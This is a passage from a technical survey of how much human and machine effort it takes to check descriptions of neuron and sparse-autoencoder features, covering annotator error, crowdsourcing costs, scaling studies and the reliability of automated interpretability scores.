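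Repeated labels add less information when annotators' errors are correlated. If the errors of any two annotators have a correlation of ρ, the average of m answers is only as precise as the average of m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, seven answers give about the same precision as three independent ones, and no number of answers gives more precision than five independent ones.

Agreement between annotators is a poor guide to the errors they share. Suppose all annotators mislabel the same 10% of texts and err independently on 3.3% of the rest, for an average error rate of 13%. Two annotators will agree on 94% of texts, and an auditor who assumed that all errors were independent would infer an error rate of only 3%. The Dawid and Skene method has the same weakness, since it treats the one annotator who avoids a common mistake as unreliable. High agreement means even less for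 rare concepts, because two annotators who answer "no" for every text agree perfectly while missing every example of the concept.

The texts can also lead all the annotators to the same mistake. In the BERT experiment, the meanings people found depended on the dataset, so a panel reading only one dataset could have agreed on a meaning that failed on the next. Exposing that mistake would take texts from another source, not more annotators reading the same ones. To catch misunderstood instructions, the auditor can include passages whose answers she already knows, though these test only whether annotators share her idea of the concept.

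Even when people answer correctly, the available descriptions may all fail to fit the feature. The network may use a concept that has no word, or a feature may fire on both sarcasm and legal disclaimers. Readers can agree on every label while the best description is still wrong on a share ν of the texts. Kääriäinen showed that this alone can raise the number of judgements needed to order 1/ε², even with only two candidate rules and no labeling mistakes.

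Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, study this case for random judging. In their hard example, the true answers on a large set of rare texts look like tosses of a slightly biased coin, and each candidate rule labels these texts all "yes" or all "no". Asking about the same text twice gives the same answer, so only new texts help show which rule is better. The number of judgements needed depends on K, the largest number of texts on which two candidate rules can differ. If K is finite, this number is at most of order K^(1/3) d^(2/3)/ε, apart from logarithms and the terms in δ. An earlier bound had K in place of K^(1/3) d^(2/3).

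For a cutoff on a collection of a million texts, K can be a million and d is 1, so the new bound is about 100/ε. At ε = 1% that is 10,000 judgements, the same as 1/ε² gives. At ε = 0.1% it is 100,000, compared with a million for 1/ε². The learner achieves this bound partly by memorising the answers it has seen, which lowers its error on the collection but doesn't give the auditor a better description.

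Asking several readers about the same texts helps to separate these problems. More answers will help if the readers contradict each other, but not if they agree and the feature's activity doesn't match their answers. In that case, the auditor has to decide whether the readers misunderstood the concept or the description is wrong.

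## What human checks have cost, and whether larger models make them harder

Having several people judge every example quickly becomes expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, calculated this cost for image models and then cut it about fortyfold. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a page with a neuron's description and 15 photographs, and ticked the photographs that contained the concept. A page took about 15 seconds and paid $0.05, or about $12 an hour. With Amazon's fee of $0.01 per page, each judgement of a single photograph cost $0.004.

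They scored each description by the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept. Unlike recall, correlation also falls when the concept appears but the neuron does not fire. Calculating the correlation exactly requires a judgement on every image. With 50,000 photographs and three workers judging each, one description requires 150,000 judgements, which cost about $600 and take 42 hours of work. Checking a few thousand neurons this way could cost around $1 million.

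### Showing people the images that matter

The correlation is an average over all N images:

ρ = (1/N) Σ āᵢ c̄ᵢ

Here āᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i, and c̄ᵢ records whether the concept is present (1 or 0). The bars mean both lists are rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 photographs, and a neuron fires equally strongly on exactly those 50. After rescaling, each of the 50 adds about 999 to the sum, and each of the others adds about 0.001. Those 50 photographs make up 99.9% of the total, but a random sample of 180 photographs has an 84% chance of missing them all.

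Importance sampling shows people the influential photographs more often. The estimate varies least if each photograph's chance of selection is proportional to the size of its contribution:

q\*(xᵢ) ∝ |āᵢ c̄ᵢ|

An auditor can't use this rule directly, because c̄ᵢ depends on answers that people have yet to give. Oikarinen and colleagues replace it with a guess from SigLIP, a cheap model that scores how well words match an image. They then mix in some random selection:

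q(xᵢ) = 0.8 q_SigLIP(xᵢ) + 0.2 p(xᵢ)

where p(xᵢ) = 1/N is the chance of selection in a random sample.

Showing mostly influential photographs would distort the average, so each answer gets a weight of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ). If a photograph is 50 times as likely to come up as it would be at random, its answer counts a fiftieth as much. The random part of the mixture protects against SigLIP's mistakes by giving every photograph at least a fifth of its normal chance of selection, so no answer can count more than five times as much as it would in a random sample.

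With this method, Oikarinen and colleagues needed about 13 times fewer images for the same accuracy, but the benefit varied with how well SigLIP detected a neuron's concept. In a simulation with 180 images per neuron, guided selection cut the average error in the correlation from 68% to 9% for the 1,059 neurons whose concepts SigLIP detected almost perfectly. For the 217 whose concepts it detected little better than chance, the error was 27% with or without guided selection. The method would therefore help an auditor least with concepts that the guiding model detects poorly, which might include the subtler forms of deception.

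### Getting more out of three answers

To deal with workers' mistakes, the study pools their answers with Bayes' rule. If R stands for the answers on one image and C for the concept being present, then

P(C | R) = P(R | C) P(C) / [P(R | C) P(C) + P(R | not C) P(not C)]

With y "yes" answers, n "no" answers and an error rate of η, P(R | C) is (1 − η)^y η^n, and P(R | not C) is η^y (1 − η)^n. The prior, P(C), is the probability that the concept is present before anyone has answered. It can be 5% for every image, or SigLIP's estimate for each image.

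The table shows the result for three workers with an error rate of 23%.

| Answers | Majority vote | Pooled, prior of 5% | Pooled, prior of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 yes | present | 66% | 98% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | present | 15% | 83% |
| 1 yes, 2 no | absent | 1.5% | 31% |
| 3 no | absent | 0.1% | 4% |

If two of three raters say an image contains the concept, a majority vote labels it "yes", but with a prior of 5% the probability that it contains the concept is only 15%. The correlation uses this probability directly, so an uncertain image counts as partly containing the concept. Pooling the raters' answers cut the number of raters needed per image about threefold.

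The error rate comes from a trial on ten neurons in the image classifier ResNet-50, with 600 images per neuron and nine workers per image. The images came from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with known classes, so the researchers could count mistakes. In an earlier version of the work, Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of 13% on five neurons with unambiguous concepts such as "lizard". An auditor who measured error only on easy concepts would therefore plan for too few repeats.

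More careful raters would also help. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement between raters, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.40 for the workers in the trial and 0.77 when three of the researchers judged a sample. It fell to 0.27 for one model and 0.19 for the other in the main study. The true error rate in the main study may have been above 23%, although kappa also tends to fall when concepts are rare.

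### What a $2.16 check can establish

Together, the two methods cut the cost of a check about fortyfold. The main study used 180 images per neuron and three workers per image, so each description needed 540 judgements. At $0.004 per judgement, checking a description cost $2.16 and took about nine minutes of work. The study checked 1,000 descriptions, which five automated methods had written for 100 neurons in each of two image models. It cost $2,160 in total, whereas random selection and majority votes would have cost roughly $90,000.

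The descriptions matched neuron activations poorly. Oikarinen and colleagues report best correlations of about 0.2, which means that the presence of the described concept accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. The best method, Linear Explanations, was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations. Two newer methods that use language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focus on the images that activate a neuron most and so produce overly specific descriptions.

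Even the 0.2 figure depends on SigLIP's predictions. With SigLIP supplying the prior, Linear Explanations averaged 0.18 on ResNet-50 and 0.25 on a vision transformer. With the same 5% prior for every image, it averaged 0.13 and 0.10, and its lead over the next method was no longer statistically significant. Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to write its descriptions, so SigLIP errors that affected both the descriptions and the prior could have raised its scores. But the 5% prior leaves more of the workers' errors in the data, and random errors pull a correlation towards zero. The true averages could lie between those obtained with the two priors.

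At this price, the expected error in the correlation is about 20% of its value with the SigLIP prior and 25% with the flat prior. That is accurate enough to tell a good description from a useless one, but an auditor who wants to guarantee that every description is accurate would have to pay for more judgements. The test covered neurons, many of which are polysemantic, so descriptions of SAE features might score higher.

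### Judging the data once

A check at $2.16 still has to be repeated for each description. An auditor can avoid this by having people mark which concepts appear in each example, once, and then letting a computer compare the marks with every feature. The effort becomes

effort = concepts × examples × repeats for error × time per judgement

and the number of features drops out.

Network Dissection (2017) used Broden, a collection of images in which people had outlined the pixels belonging to each concept. A computer compared each unit's activity with the outlines and labelled the unit with the concept that overlapped most. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) say it is the first framework they know of for comparing how interpretable different models are. Their main objection is that it can recognise only concepts in Broden's vocabulary.

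Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, apply the same idea to SAEs. They reuse two public collections, one of birds with 312 marked attributes and one of everyday scenes with marked objects. A computer looks for the features whose firing best matches each concept, scoring the match by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

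F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The search can combine several features, in case feature splitting has divided "striped belly" into stripes and bellies. It picks the feature that fits best, sets aside the images that feature covers, and looks for another feature to cover the rest. It stops when a new feature no longer improves F1. The researchers also subtract the score of an untrained SAE, since a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a match by chance.

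At the crowdsourcing study's prices, marking one concept in all 50,000 images costs $600, as much as about 278 separate checks at $2.16 each. Marking every concept in all the images is therefore cheaper than checking each feature separately if the dictionary has more than about 278 features per concept. With 1,000 concepts, the marking would cost $600,000 whether the dictionary had 300,000 features or 12 million. The auditor could also reuse the judgements after retraining the SAE, because they concern the images and not the features. This is a considerable advantage because two training runs may share less than half their features.

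But a list of 1,000 concepts can't describe 12 million features in much detail. The list would have to grow with the dictionary, and each added concept would cost $600. A collection of 50,000 images would also contain only about five examples of a concept that appears in one of every 10,000 images. Marking the data once therefore suits a targeted audit much better than a full one.

### Larger image models

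If the features of larger models were harder to understand, auditing each one would take more judgements, repeats or time. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) is the biggest test of whether they are harder to understand. It compared nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

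The researchers picked 84 units at random from each of nine models. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Thirty people judged each unit. Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, where guessing would give 50%. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and participants did better on GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest model, than on the newest ones. Neither more training data nor higher accuracy at classifying images made units easier to understand.

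An accuracy of 80% makes the units look better understood than they are, because the two new images came from opposite extremes of the unit's activations. When the researchers made the test harder for two of the models by using images with slightly less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply. Participants had learned what activated a unit most, but not much about the rest of its behaviour.

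Colin and colleagues also found that people can choose correctly by elimination, without understanding the unit. They replaced the nine strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about it. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. In the original study, ResNet-50 had looked slightly easier to understand, at 83% against 80%. But it was only 23 points above its new baseline, while the transformer was 27 above its own, which reverses the order. Differences of a few points between the nine models therefore mean little, although a steep decline with size would probably still have been visible.

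Comparing models by their neurons can also hide differences in how easy they are to understand. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments with 481 participants that people understood features from dictionary methods such as SAEs more easily than neurons, especially in deeper layers. ResNet-50 was easier to understand than VGG16, but only when the comparison used dictionary features. ResNet-50's neurons seem to mix more concepts, which hid this advantage in the neuron comparison.

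*Capability ≠ Interpretability* avoids both problems by using SAE features and tasks that participants can't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. Participants saw images that activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it activated. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to activate in a new image. Others wrote a short description of the feature.

The score for a click depends on p, the share of the image with a lower heatmap value than the clicked spot. If p_μ is that share for a spot of average heat, a click on a hotter spot scores

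s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ)

so an average spot scores 0.5 and the hottest scores 1. If the average lies at the 70th percentile and the click lands on the 97th, the score is 0.95. The researchers scored descriptions by their plausibility, meaning how closely a separate model matched them to the images, and by agreement, meaning how similar different people's descriptions were. The table gives the median for each of the six models, with clicks on a scale of 0 to 100.

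| Model | Locating (clicks) | Plausibility of descriptions | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

ViT-S and ViT-B are the only pair that differ mainly in size, with ViT-B twice as wide. People located ViT-B's features more accurately and agreed more about them, while plausibility hardly changed. One pair is too few to establish a trend, but this one gives no sign that larger models have features that are harder to understand.

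The four models in the lower rows are foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations without a fixed set of classes. They are about the same size as ViT-B, but all four scored below it on every measure. A model's performance on other tasks did not predict its scores. Models scored higher if their features fired in small, well-defined areas and their representations followed the broad categories people use. How a model was trained thus seems to matter more than its size, at least over this range.

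Participants' confidence didn't reliably indicate whether they had understood a feature. They were most confident about DINOv2, which ranked last on locating and agreement. An auditor therefore can't save much effort by rechecking only the features people found difficult.

### Larger dictionaries

Model size and dictionary size can have different effects. Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of two image models, then tested whether features matched to a concept responded when that concept was added to or removed from an image. They used an image generator to change one thing at a time, such as giving a plain-breasted bird a spotted breast or removing an umbrella from a street scene, and checked the edited images by hand. If the matches are right, the "spotted breast" features should start firing after the first edit, and the "umbrella" features should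 stop after the second.

In the bird images, the widely used TopK SAEs matched the marked concepts better as their dictionaries grew, up to about 2,000 features. But the response to the edits was strongest at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. In the everyday scenes, three of the four SAE types responded less well past a certain dictionary size, while the fourth kept improving up to 2,048 features. The researchers recommend a moderate dictionary size.

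For an auditor, this could mean that a larger dictionary has more features to describe and that each one fits human concepts less well. The evidence is limited, though. The largest dictionary was thousands of times smaller than GPT-4's. The main tests also allowed at most three features per concept, so a concept split into five clear pieces could score badly even if a person could describe every piece. A narrow feature may also have a good description that isn't on the list of concepts.

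### Models built to be interpretable

By contrast, *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (Guide Labs, August 2026) reports that larger language models separate human concepts more cleanly, provided that developers train them to do so. Guide Labs is a company that builds such models, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

Guide Labs starts from a fixed library of more than 33,000 concepts and marks where they occur in the training text. During training, the model has to express its internal activity as a sum of three parts:

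activity = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

The known concepts come from the library, and the model finds the discovered ones itself. Training rewards the model for detecting the known concepts correctly and for keeping the two groups from carrying the same information. For each measure of interpretability m, the company fitted a curve of the form

m = e ± (A P^(−α) + B D^(−β))

where P is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and e is the value that m approaches as both grow. A larger α means that the measure improves faster with model size, and a larger β that it improves faster with data.

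Larger size mainly helped the models detect known concepts and keep the two groups apart, while more data mainly helped each concept's effect on the output match its human description. The company also used small models to predict four measures for its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B. Three came out close to the prediction, and the fourth was better than predicted.

This doesn't contradict the results for image models, because Zimmermann and colleagues tested models that nobody had trained to be interpretable in this way. They concluded that scale alone would not make models interpretable and that developers would have to design for it. Guide Labs' measures are also automatic, so they don't show how long a person takes to check a description or how often raters get it wrong, though a cleaner division between known and discovered concepts might make that work easier. If the approach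 works on frontier models, its main benefit to auditors could be the fixed library of known concepts, which would stay at about 33,000 however large the model became. People would still have to describe and check the discovered concepts.

### Time per feature, and the gap for language models

Dividing the totals in three of these studies gives a rough time and cost per neuron or feature. In the studies by Zimmermann and Colin, the time per answer includes instructions and practice.

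| Study | What a person does | Time per answer | Answers per feature | Time per feature | Cost per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oikarinen and colleagues | ticks images that fit a description | 1 second | 540 | 9 minutes | $2.16 |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | picks the more activating of two images | 17 seconds | 30 | 8 minutes | about $3.60 |
| Colin and colleagues | clicks on an image or writes a description | 17–22 seconds | 2 or 3 | under 1 minute | about $0.22 |

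The middle row uses the researchers' estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Colin and colleagues deliberately kept the figure in the bottom row low because they had found in a pilot that testing more features improved their estimate for a whole model more than testing each feature repeatedly. Two or three answers per feature are enough to estimate an average, but an auditor who needs to judge each feature would need more.

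These times are for images, which people can take in at a glance. A passage of 32 tokens is about 24 words and takes about six seconds to read at 250 words a minute. If text needed the same 540 judgements, a check would take 54 minutes instead of nine and cost about $13 at the same hourly rate and fee. Many concepts that matter for safety need longer passages. Judging whether a model misled its user in a 1,000-word conversation takes at least four minutes of reading, so 540 such judgements would take at least 36 hours. The earlier assumption of ten seconds per answer is therefore reasonable for short passages but much too low for whole conversations.

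Researchers have run at least one careful human test on a language model. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) judged 105 SAE features from SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model. They looked at five short passages at a time, four of which activated a feature, and tried to pick the one that did not. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For the strongest activations, they were right 78% of the time. Their accuracy was above 80% on about a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

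Each feature took 10 to 20 rounds of this test. Five 32-token passages take about half a minute to read at normal speed, so a feature would take roughly 5 to 10 minutes, similar to the longer image studies, though this is estimated from the amount of text rather than recorded times. The judges were the researchers themselves, who know SAEs well and probably make fewer mistakes than hired workers.

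None of these human studies compares language models of different sizes, so applying their results to frontier models requires a large extrapolation. Zimmermann's largest model had 89 million parameters, and GPT-3 has about 2,000 times as many. A study of the five Gemma 3 models, which already have SAEs of matching sizes, could fill part of the gap fairly cheaply. Testing 100 features in each model, with 15 rounds per feature and half a minute per round, would take about 63 hours, or $1,000 at $16 an hour. Recording the time and accuracy of each answer would show whether features in larger models need more repeats, more time or neither. The test should include both the small dictionaries and the largest ones, because the rare features that a bigger model adds may appear only in the largest.

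## Descriptions written and scored by machines

The crowdsourced check of one neuron's description took nine minutes of human work and cost $2.16. A language model can write a description and give it a quick test for less than a cent. Researchers call this automated interpretability and rely on it for dictionaries with thousands or millions of features. It reduces the share of judgements left to people, the last factor in the accounting identity, but only as far as auditors can trust the machines' scores.

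### From examples to a description

The pipeline that Paulo and colleagues built, which several later studies adapted, has three steps:

1. Run the model under audit on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires.
2. For each feature, pick 40 passages of 32 tokens, mark the tokens on which it fires, and ask a language model (here Llama 3.1 70B) what they have in common.
3. Give the description and a fresh set of passages to a scoring model, which predicts where the feature fires. Compare its predictions with the recorded activations.

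If the writing model in the second step sees only the passages that activate a feature most strongly, it tends to write a narrow description that fails on weaker activations. Passages from the whole activation range give better coverage, but the description sometimes becomes too broad to mean much. The test passages also have to cover the whole range, or a narrow description will look perfect. Paulo and colleagues therefore test each description on ten passages from each tenth of the range, plus 100 on which the feature doesn't fire.

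The sampled text does not test every feature fairly. In a 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features did not fire once in the 10 million tokens. With text closer to the SAE's training data, 1% did not fire. Paulo and colleagues also expect passages of 32 tokens to be too short for features that depend on a longer context, which could include features for anything that develops over a whole conversation.

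### Testing a description by prediction

Simulation is the oldest scoring method. OpenAI researchers introduced it in 2023, when they had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2. A scoring model reads the description and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. This takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually test only a few passages per feature.

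In detection, the scoring model only has to predict whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. Because the feature does not fire in some of the passages, detection can measure precision as well as recall. But passages chosen at random from those where the feature does not fire are a weak test of precision. The overly broad description "stop", from the example in the first section, would usually pass because few random passages contain the word.

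Fuzzing gives the scoring model passages with some tokens marked, and the model classifies whether the marked tokens match the description. A description that gives the right topic but the wrong words can pass detection and fail fuzzing. One that gives the right words but leaves out the context tends to pass fuzzing and fail detection, so using both tests is more informative than using either alone.

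EleutherAI also asked a model to write ten passages that fit a description, then checked whether the feature fired on them. Overly broad descriptions are more likely to fail this test, since a model told only "stop" may write about a bus stop. For a significant fraction of 300 descriptions of GPT-2 features, none of the passages activated the feature. The descriptions might have left out some context, or the model might have been bad at writing examples.

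### Features that act on the output

All of these tests are based on which texts make a feature fire, so they can reject a true description of what the feature does. EleutherAI examined one feature in a small Pythia model that fired on unrelated function words and punctuation, and Llama found no pattern in them. The feature made the tokens "she", "her" and "herself" more likely, so a good description would be "makes female pronouns more likely". For that description to pass the detection test, a scoring model would have to work out from each passage whether Pythia was about to write such a pronoun, which means reproducing part of Pythia's computation. An auditor who kept only high-scoring descriptions would probably discard this one.

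Intervention scoring tests such descriptions directly. The model under audit continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once while researchers alter the feature's activity. The scoring model then calculates how probable the description z is in the light of each text:

S = average of [log p(z | text with the intervention) − log p(z | ordinary text)]

A high S means that the altered text is evidence for the description. Scores are comparable only between interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough one can make a model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that look meaningless from their inputs have a describable effect.

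Even a description that passes the input tests may leave out the feature's effect on the model's output. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an agent that separately describes what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. Among 215 features of Gemma 2 2B for which both descriptions passed its tests, the two had the same meaning for only 29.3%. For 63.7%, the meanings were different but related. For example, one feature fires on mentions of tourism and promotes place names such as Malibu and Puglia. For the remaining 7%, Liu and colleagues could find no connection, as with a feature that fires on "progress" and promotes British usages such as "whilst". For many of the related pairs, the input description would give an auditor a fair but incomplete idea of the feature's effect.

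### What the machines cost

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that automatically interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Most of the saving came from replacing simulation with detection and fuzzing.

The low figures appear to include only a light test. By the price list in the same post, one description and a five-passage test for each feature would come to about $8,900 with Claude. Paulo and colleagues later priced tests with 100 passages per feature, which cost much more:

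| Test | Llama 70B, per million features | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per million features |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $5,900 | $55,000 |
| Fuzzing | $6,800 | $62,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $36,000 | $315,000 |
| Simulation, token by token | $187,000 | $2.2 million |

Writing the descriptions would cost $200 per million features, and testing them with both detection and fuzzing would cost about 60 times as much. At the Llama prices, the 12 million live features of Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would cost roughly $2,400 to describe and $152,000 to test.

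Newer methods use more computation per feature. DAFI runs experiments instead of making one guess from a fixed set of passages. It writes sentences that should activate the feature and near misses that should not, runs them through the model, and revises its descriptions for up to ten rounds. The near misses address the main weakness of random test passages. DAFI can also try every token in the model's vocabulary in a short template, which sometimes reveals triggers missing from the stored examples. On 100 features, its input descriptions scored 91.4% on a measure that combines the success rates on both kinds of sentence, against 78.3% for SAGE, an earlier agent. Because the agent writes the sentences, the score doesn't show how often a description would be right on ordinary text.

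DAFI used about 758,000 tokens per feature and SAGE about 796,000, around 20 times as many as detection and fuzzing with 100 passages each. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, used 13.3 million when Liu and colleagues let it work without a budget. They don't give prices in dollars. At the 34 cents per million tokens implied by the Llama figures above, DAFI would cost about 26 cents per feature, or $260,000 for a million features, though its underlying model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, may have a different price. This estimate is far below the $2.16 for a human check, but high enough that an agent suits a few hundred features of interest better than a whole dictionary.

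### How well machines agree with people

Machine descriptions seem to be about as good as human ones, though the direct evidence is limited. In EleutherAI's comparison, one of the researchers described 35 GPT-2 features and language models described 350, and the two sets received similar scores. A sample of 35 from one person could only have revealed a large difference. The scores also came from a language model, and EleutherAI notes that the descriptions people find good may not score best on detection and fuzzing.

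Paulo and colleagues checked machine scores against human judgment. People rated 81 descriptions from 1 to 4 on how well they fitted passages that activated the feature, with 700 passages in total. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With only 81 descriptions, the true figure for fuzzing could be between about 0.55 and 0.79, so the order of the three isn't settled. Comparing numerical summaries of the description and the passage takes much less computation, but the resulting score had a correlation of only 0.32.

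Agreement was closer in the checks published in 2026. Two SAE researchers, who could not see the machine's scores, rated DAFI's account of how input and output connect for 40 features. One agreed with the machine's pass-or-fail verdict on 38 features and the other on 37. On a larger set of features, a second language model agreed with the first on only 80.4% of verdicts of the same kind, so the human figures may be somewhat high.

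Jin and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini's predictions of whether features would fire on new text matched people's predictions 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlation is more useful because, if both figures describe the same yes-or-no answers, only about 5% or 6% of the answers were "yes", and always answering "no" would have matched people about 94% of the time.

People can also test a machine's descriptions by using them to make predictions. In *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026), five medical experts read machine descriptions of features from an SAE trained on representations of medical texts, and judged whether each feature would fire on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. But the 30 features came from the 60 with the best machine scores, so the result shows only that the best descriptions are good.

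### Scores that change with the random draw

An auditor who wants to send only the doubtful descriptions to people needs scores that stay the same when nothing important has changed. This was the subject of a large test by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They took about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the description and the wording of the description. For each change they calculated

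ICC = variation between features / (variation between features + variation within features)

where "within" means how much one feature's score moves when the pipeline changes. An ICC (intraclass correlation coefficient) of 1 means perfectly repeatable scores, and a value below 0.5 counts as poor. The table gives the results for Pythia, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
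|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

For simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring features in one random draw of text overlapped with the ten best in another draw from the same collection about as much as chance would predict. Some of the change in scores between different collections is expected, because a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia, but that reason doesn't apply to two draws from the same collection. The instability did not show in the averages. Mean detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across all four text collections. Differences between SAE designs accounted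 for at most 11% of the variation in any score, less than the pipeline choices did in every case.

The ICC also falls if the features are all about equally well described, so a low value doesn't prove that each measurement is bad. Either way, an auditor can't use the score to decide which descriptions to distrust. Averaging over several draws would help in some cases. By the standard formula for averaged measurements, raising detection's ICC to 0.75 would take about 14 draws for Pythia, where it starts at 0.18, and about 40 for Apertus. Averaging wouldn't help simulation, because its ICC is around zero.

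Fuzzing did badly even when only the wording changed, although it had agreed best with people in the earlier comparison. The experiments used one scoring model and one layer of each network, so other setups may be more stable.

### Scores earned without reading the description

Repeating a test can't reveal a flaw that is present every time. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for such flaws by writing simple rules that don't use the description. Chen mainly used 1,001 fuzzing tests of 500 GPT-2 features stored on Neuronpedia.

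The flaw is in how the software marks tokens. When the feature fires on a passage, the software marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's peak activation. When the feature doesn't fire, the software marks random tokens, but it chooses how many by counting every active token in the passages where the feature fires, including weakly active ones. As a result, passages where the feature doesn't fire have more marked tokens, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9.

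A rule that only counts the marks, and is given the number that silent passages have, achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on firing and silent passages, so guessing gives 0.5.) Being given the number helps considerably, but a rule without it still reached 0.902 on 500 further features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software. On a small set of Gemma features, the rule without the number showed no clear advantage over the language models.

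Simulation data have a similar weakness. OpenAI's files for GPT-2 XL list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages before the random ones. Predicting full activation on those five passages and none on the rest gave a correlation of 0.227 with the actual activations over 400 neurons. GPT-4's simulations, which were based on the neurons' descriptions, gave a correlation of 0.160.

The language models don't seem to have relied on the marks. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score from Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. Chen therefore doesn't claim that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong. The risk is greater when someone trains a model to do the scoring. A small scoring model that Chen trained on Neuronpedia's passages without any descriptions reached 83% of the score it reached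 when trained with the descriptions.

An auditor can guard against this by repeating the test with descriptions swapped between features. On passages built without the position and marking clues, a commercial model called Jev averaged a correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given swapped ones, over 49 features. A large gap like that is much better evidence than a high score alone.

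### The work left to people

Even with a reliable score, an auditor would not know why a description fails. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps experts find out. Three experts each spent about two hours on the 16,384 features of one SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each made 138 to 168 decisions, which a classifier extended to the remaining features.

| Category | Meaning | Share of features, by expert |
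|---|---|---|
| Well explained | the descriptions fit the examples | 45–51% |
| Noisy activation | the feature fires on examples with no common pattern | 43–46% |
| Missed syntax | the descriptions omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 0.4–7% |
| Missed context | the descriptions omit a shared topic or tone | 1–4% |
| Incoherent splitting | two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.1–0.3% |

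A better prompt might fix a description that misses a prefix, but fixing noisy activation requires retraining the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Tests that examine one feature at a time can't detect splitting, where a pattern is divided among several features. For example, one feature fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. An expert found this fault only by comparing the two features.

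One of the researchers, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, sorted 233 of the features more slowly to create a reference for measuring accuracy. Sorting by machine scores alone found only 10% of the features that were noisy according to this reference, and labeled 58% of them well explained. The experts' results, including the classifier's extensions, found 67% to 87% of them. Averaged over the five categories, F1 was 0.36 for the machine scores and 0.37 to 0.41 for individual experts. The experts' manual decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's extensions of them scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Those figures probably understate the classifier's accuracy, since the system had steered the experts towards ambiguous features. The reference is also one researcher's opinion.

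Judging whether a set of examples has a real pattern is therefore still partly human work. The experts took 47 seconds per decision on average, so making one decision per feature in this small dictionary would take one person about 214 hours. People also have to choose the texts, decide how precise a description must be for the audit's purpose, and check the scoring model against human judgements on the concepts that matter. How many descriptions they need to check depends on how often the machines are wrong.

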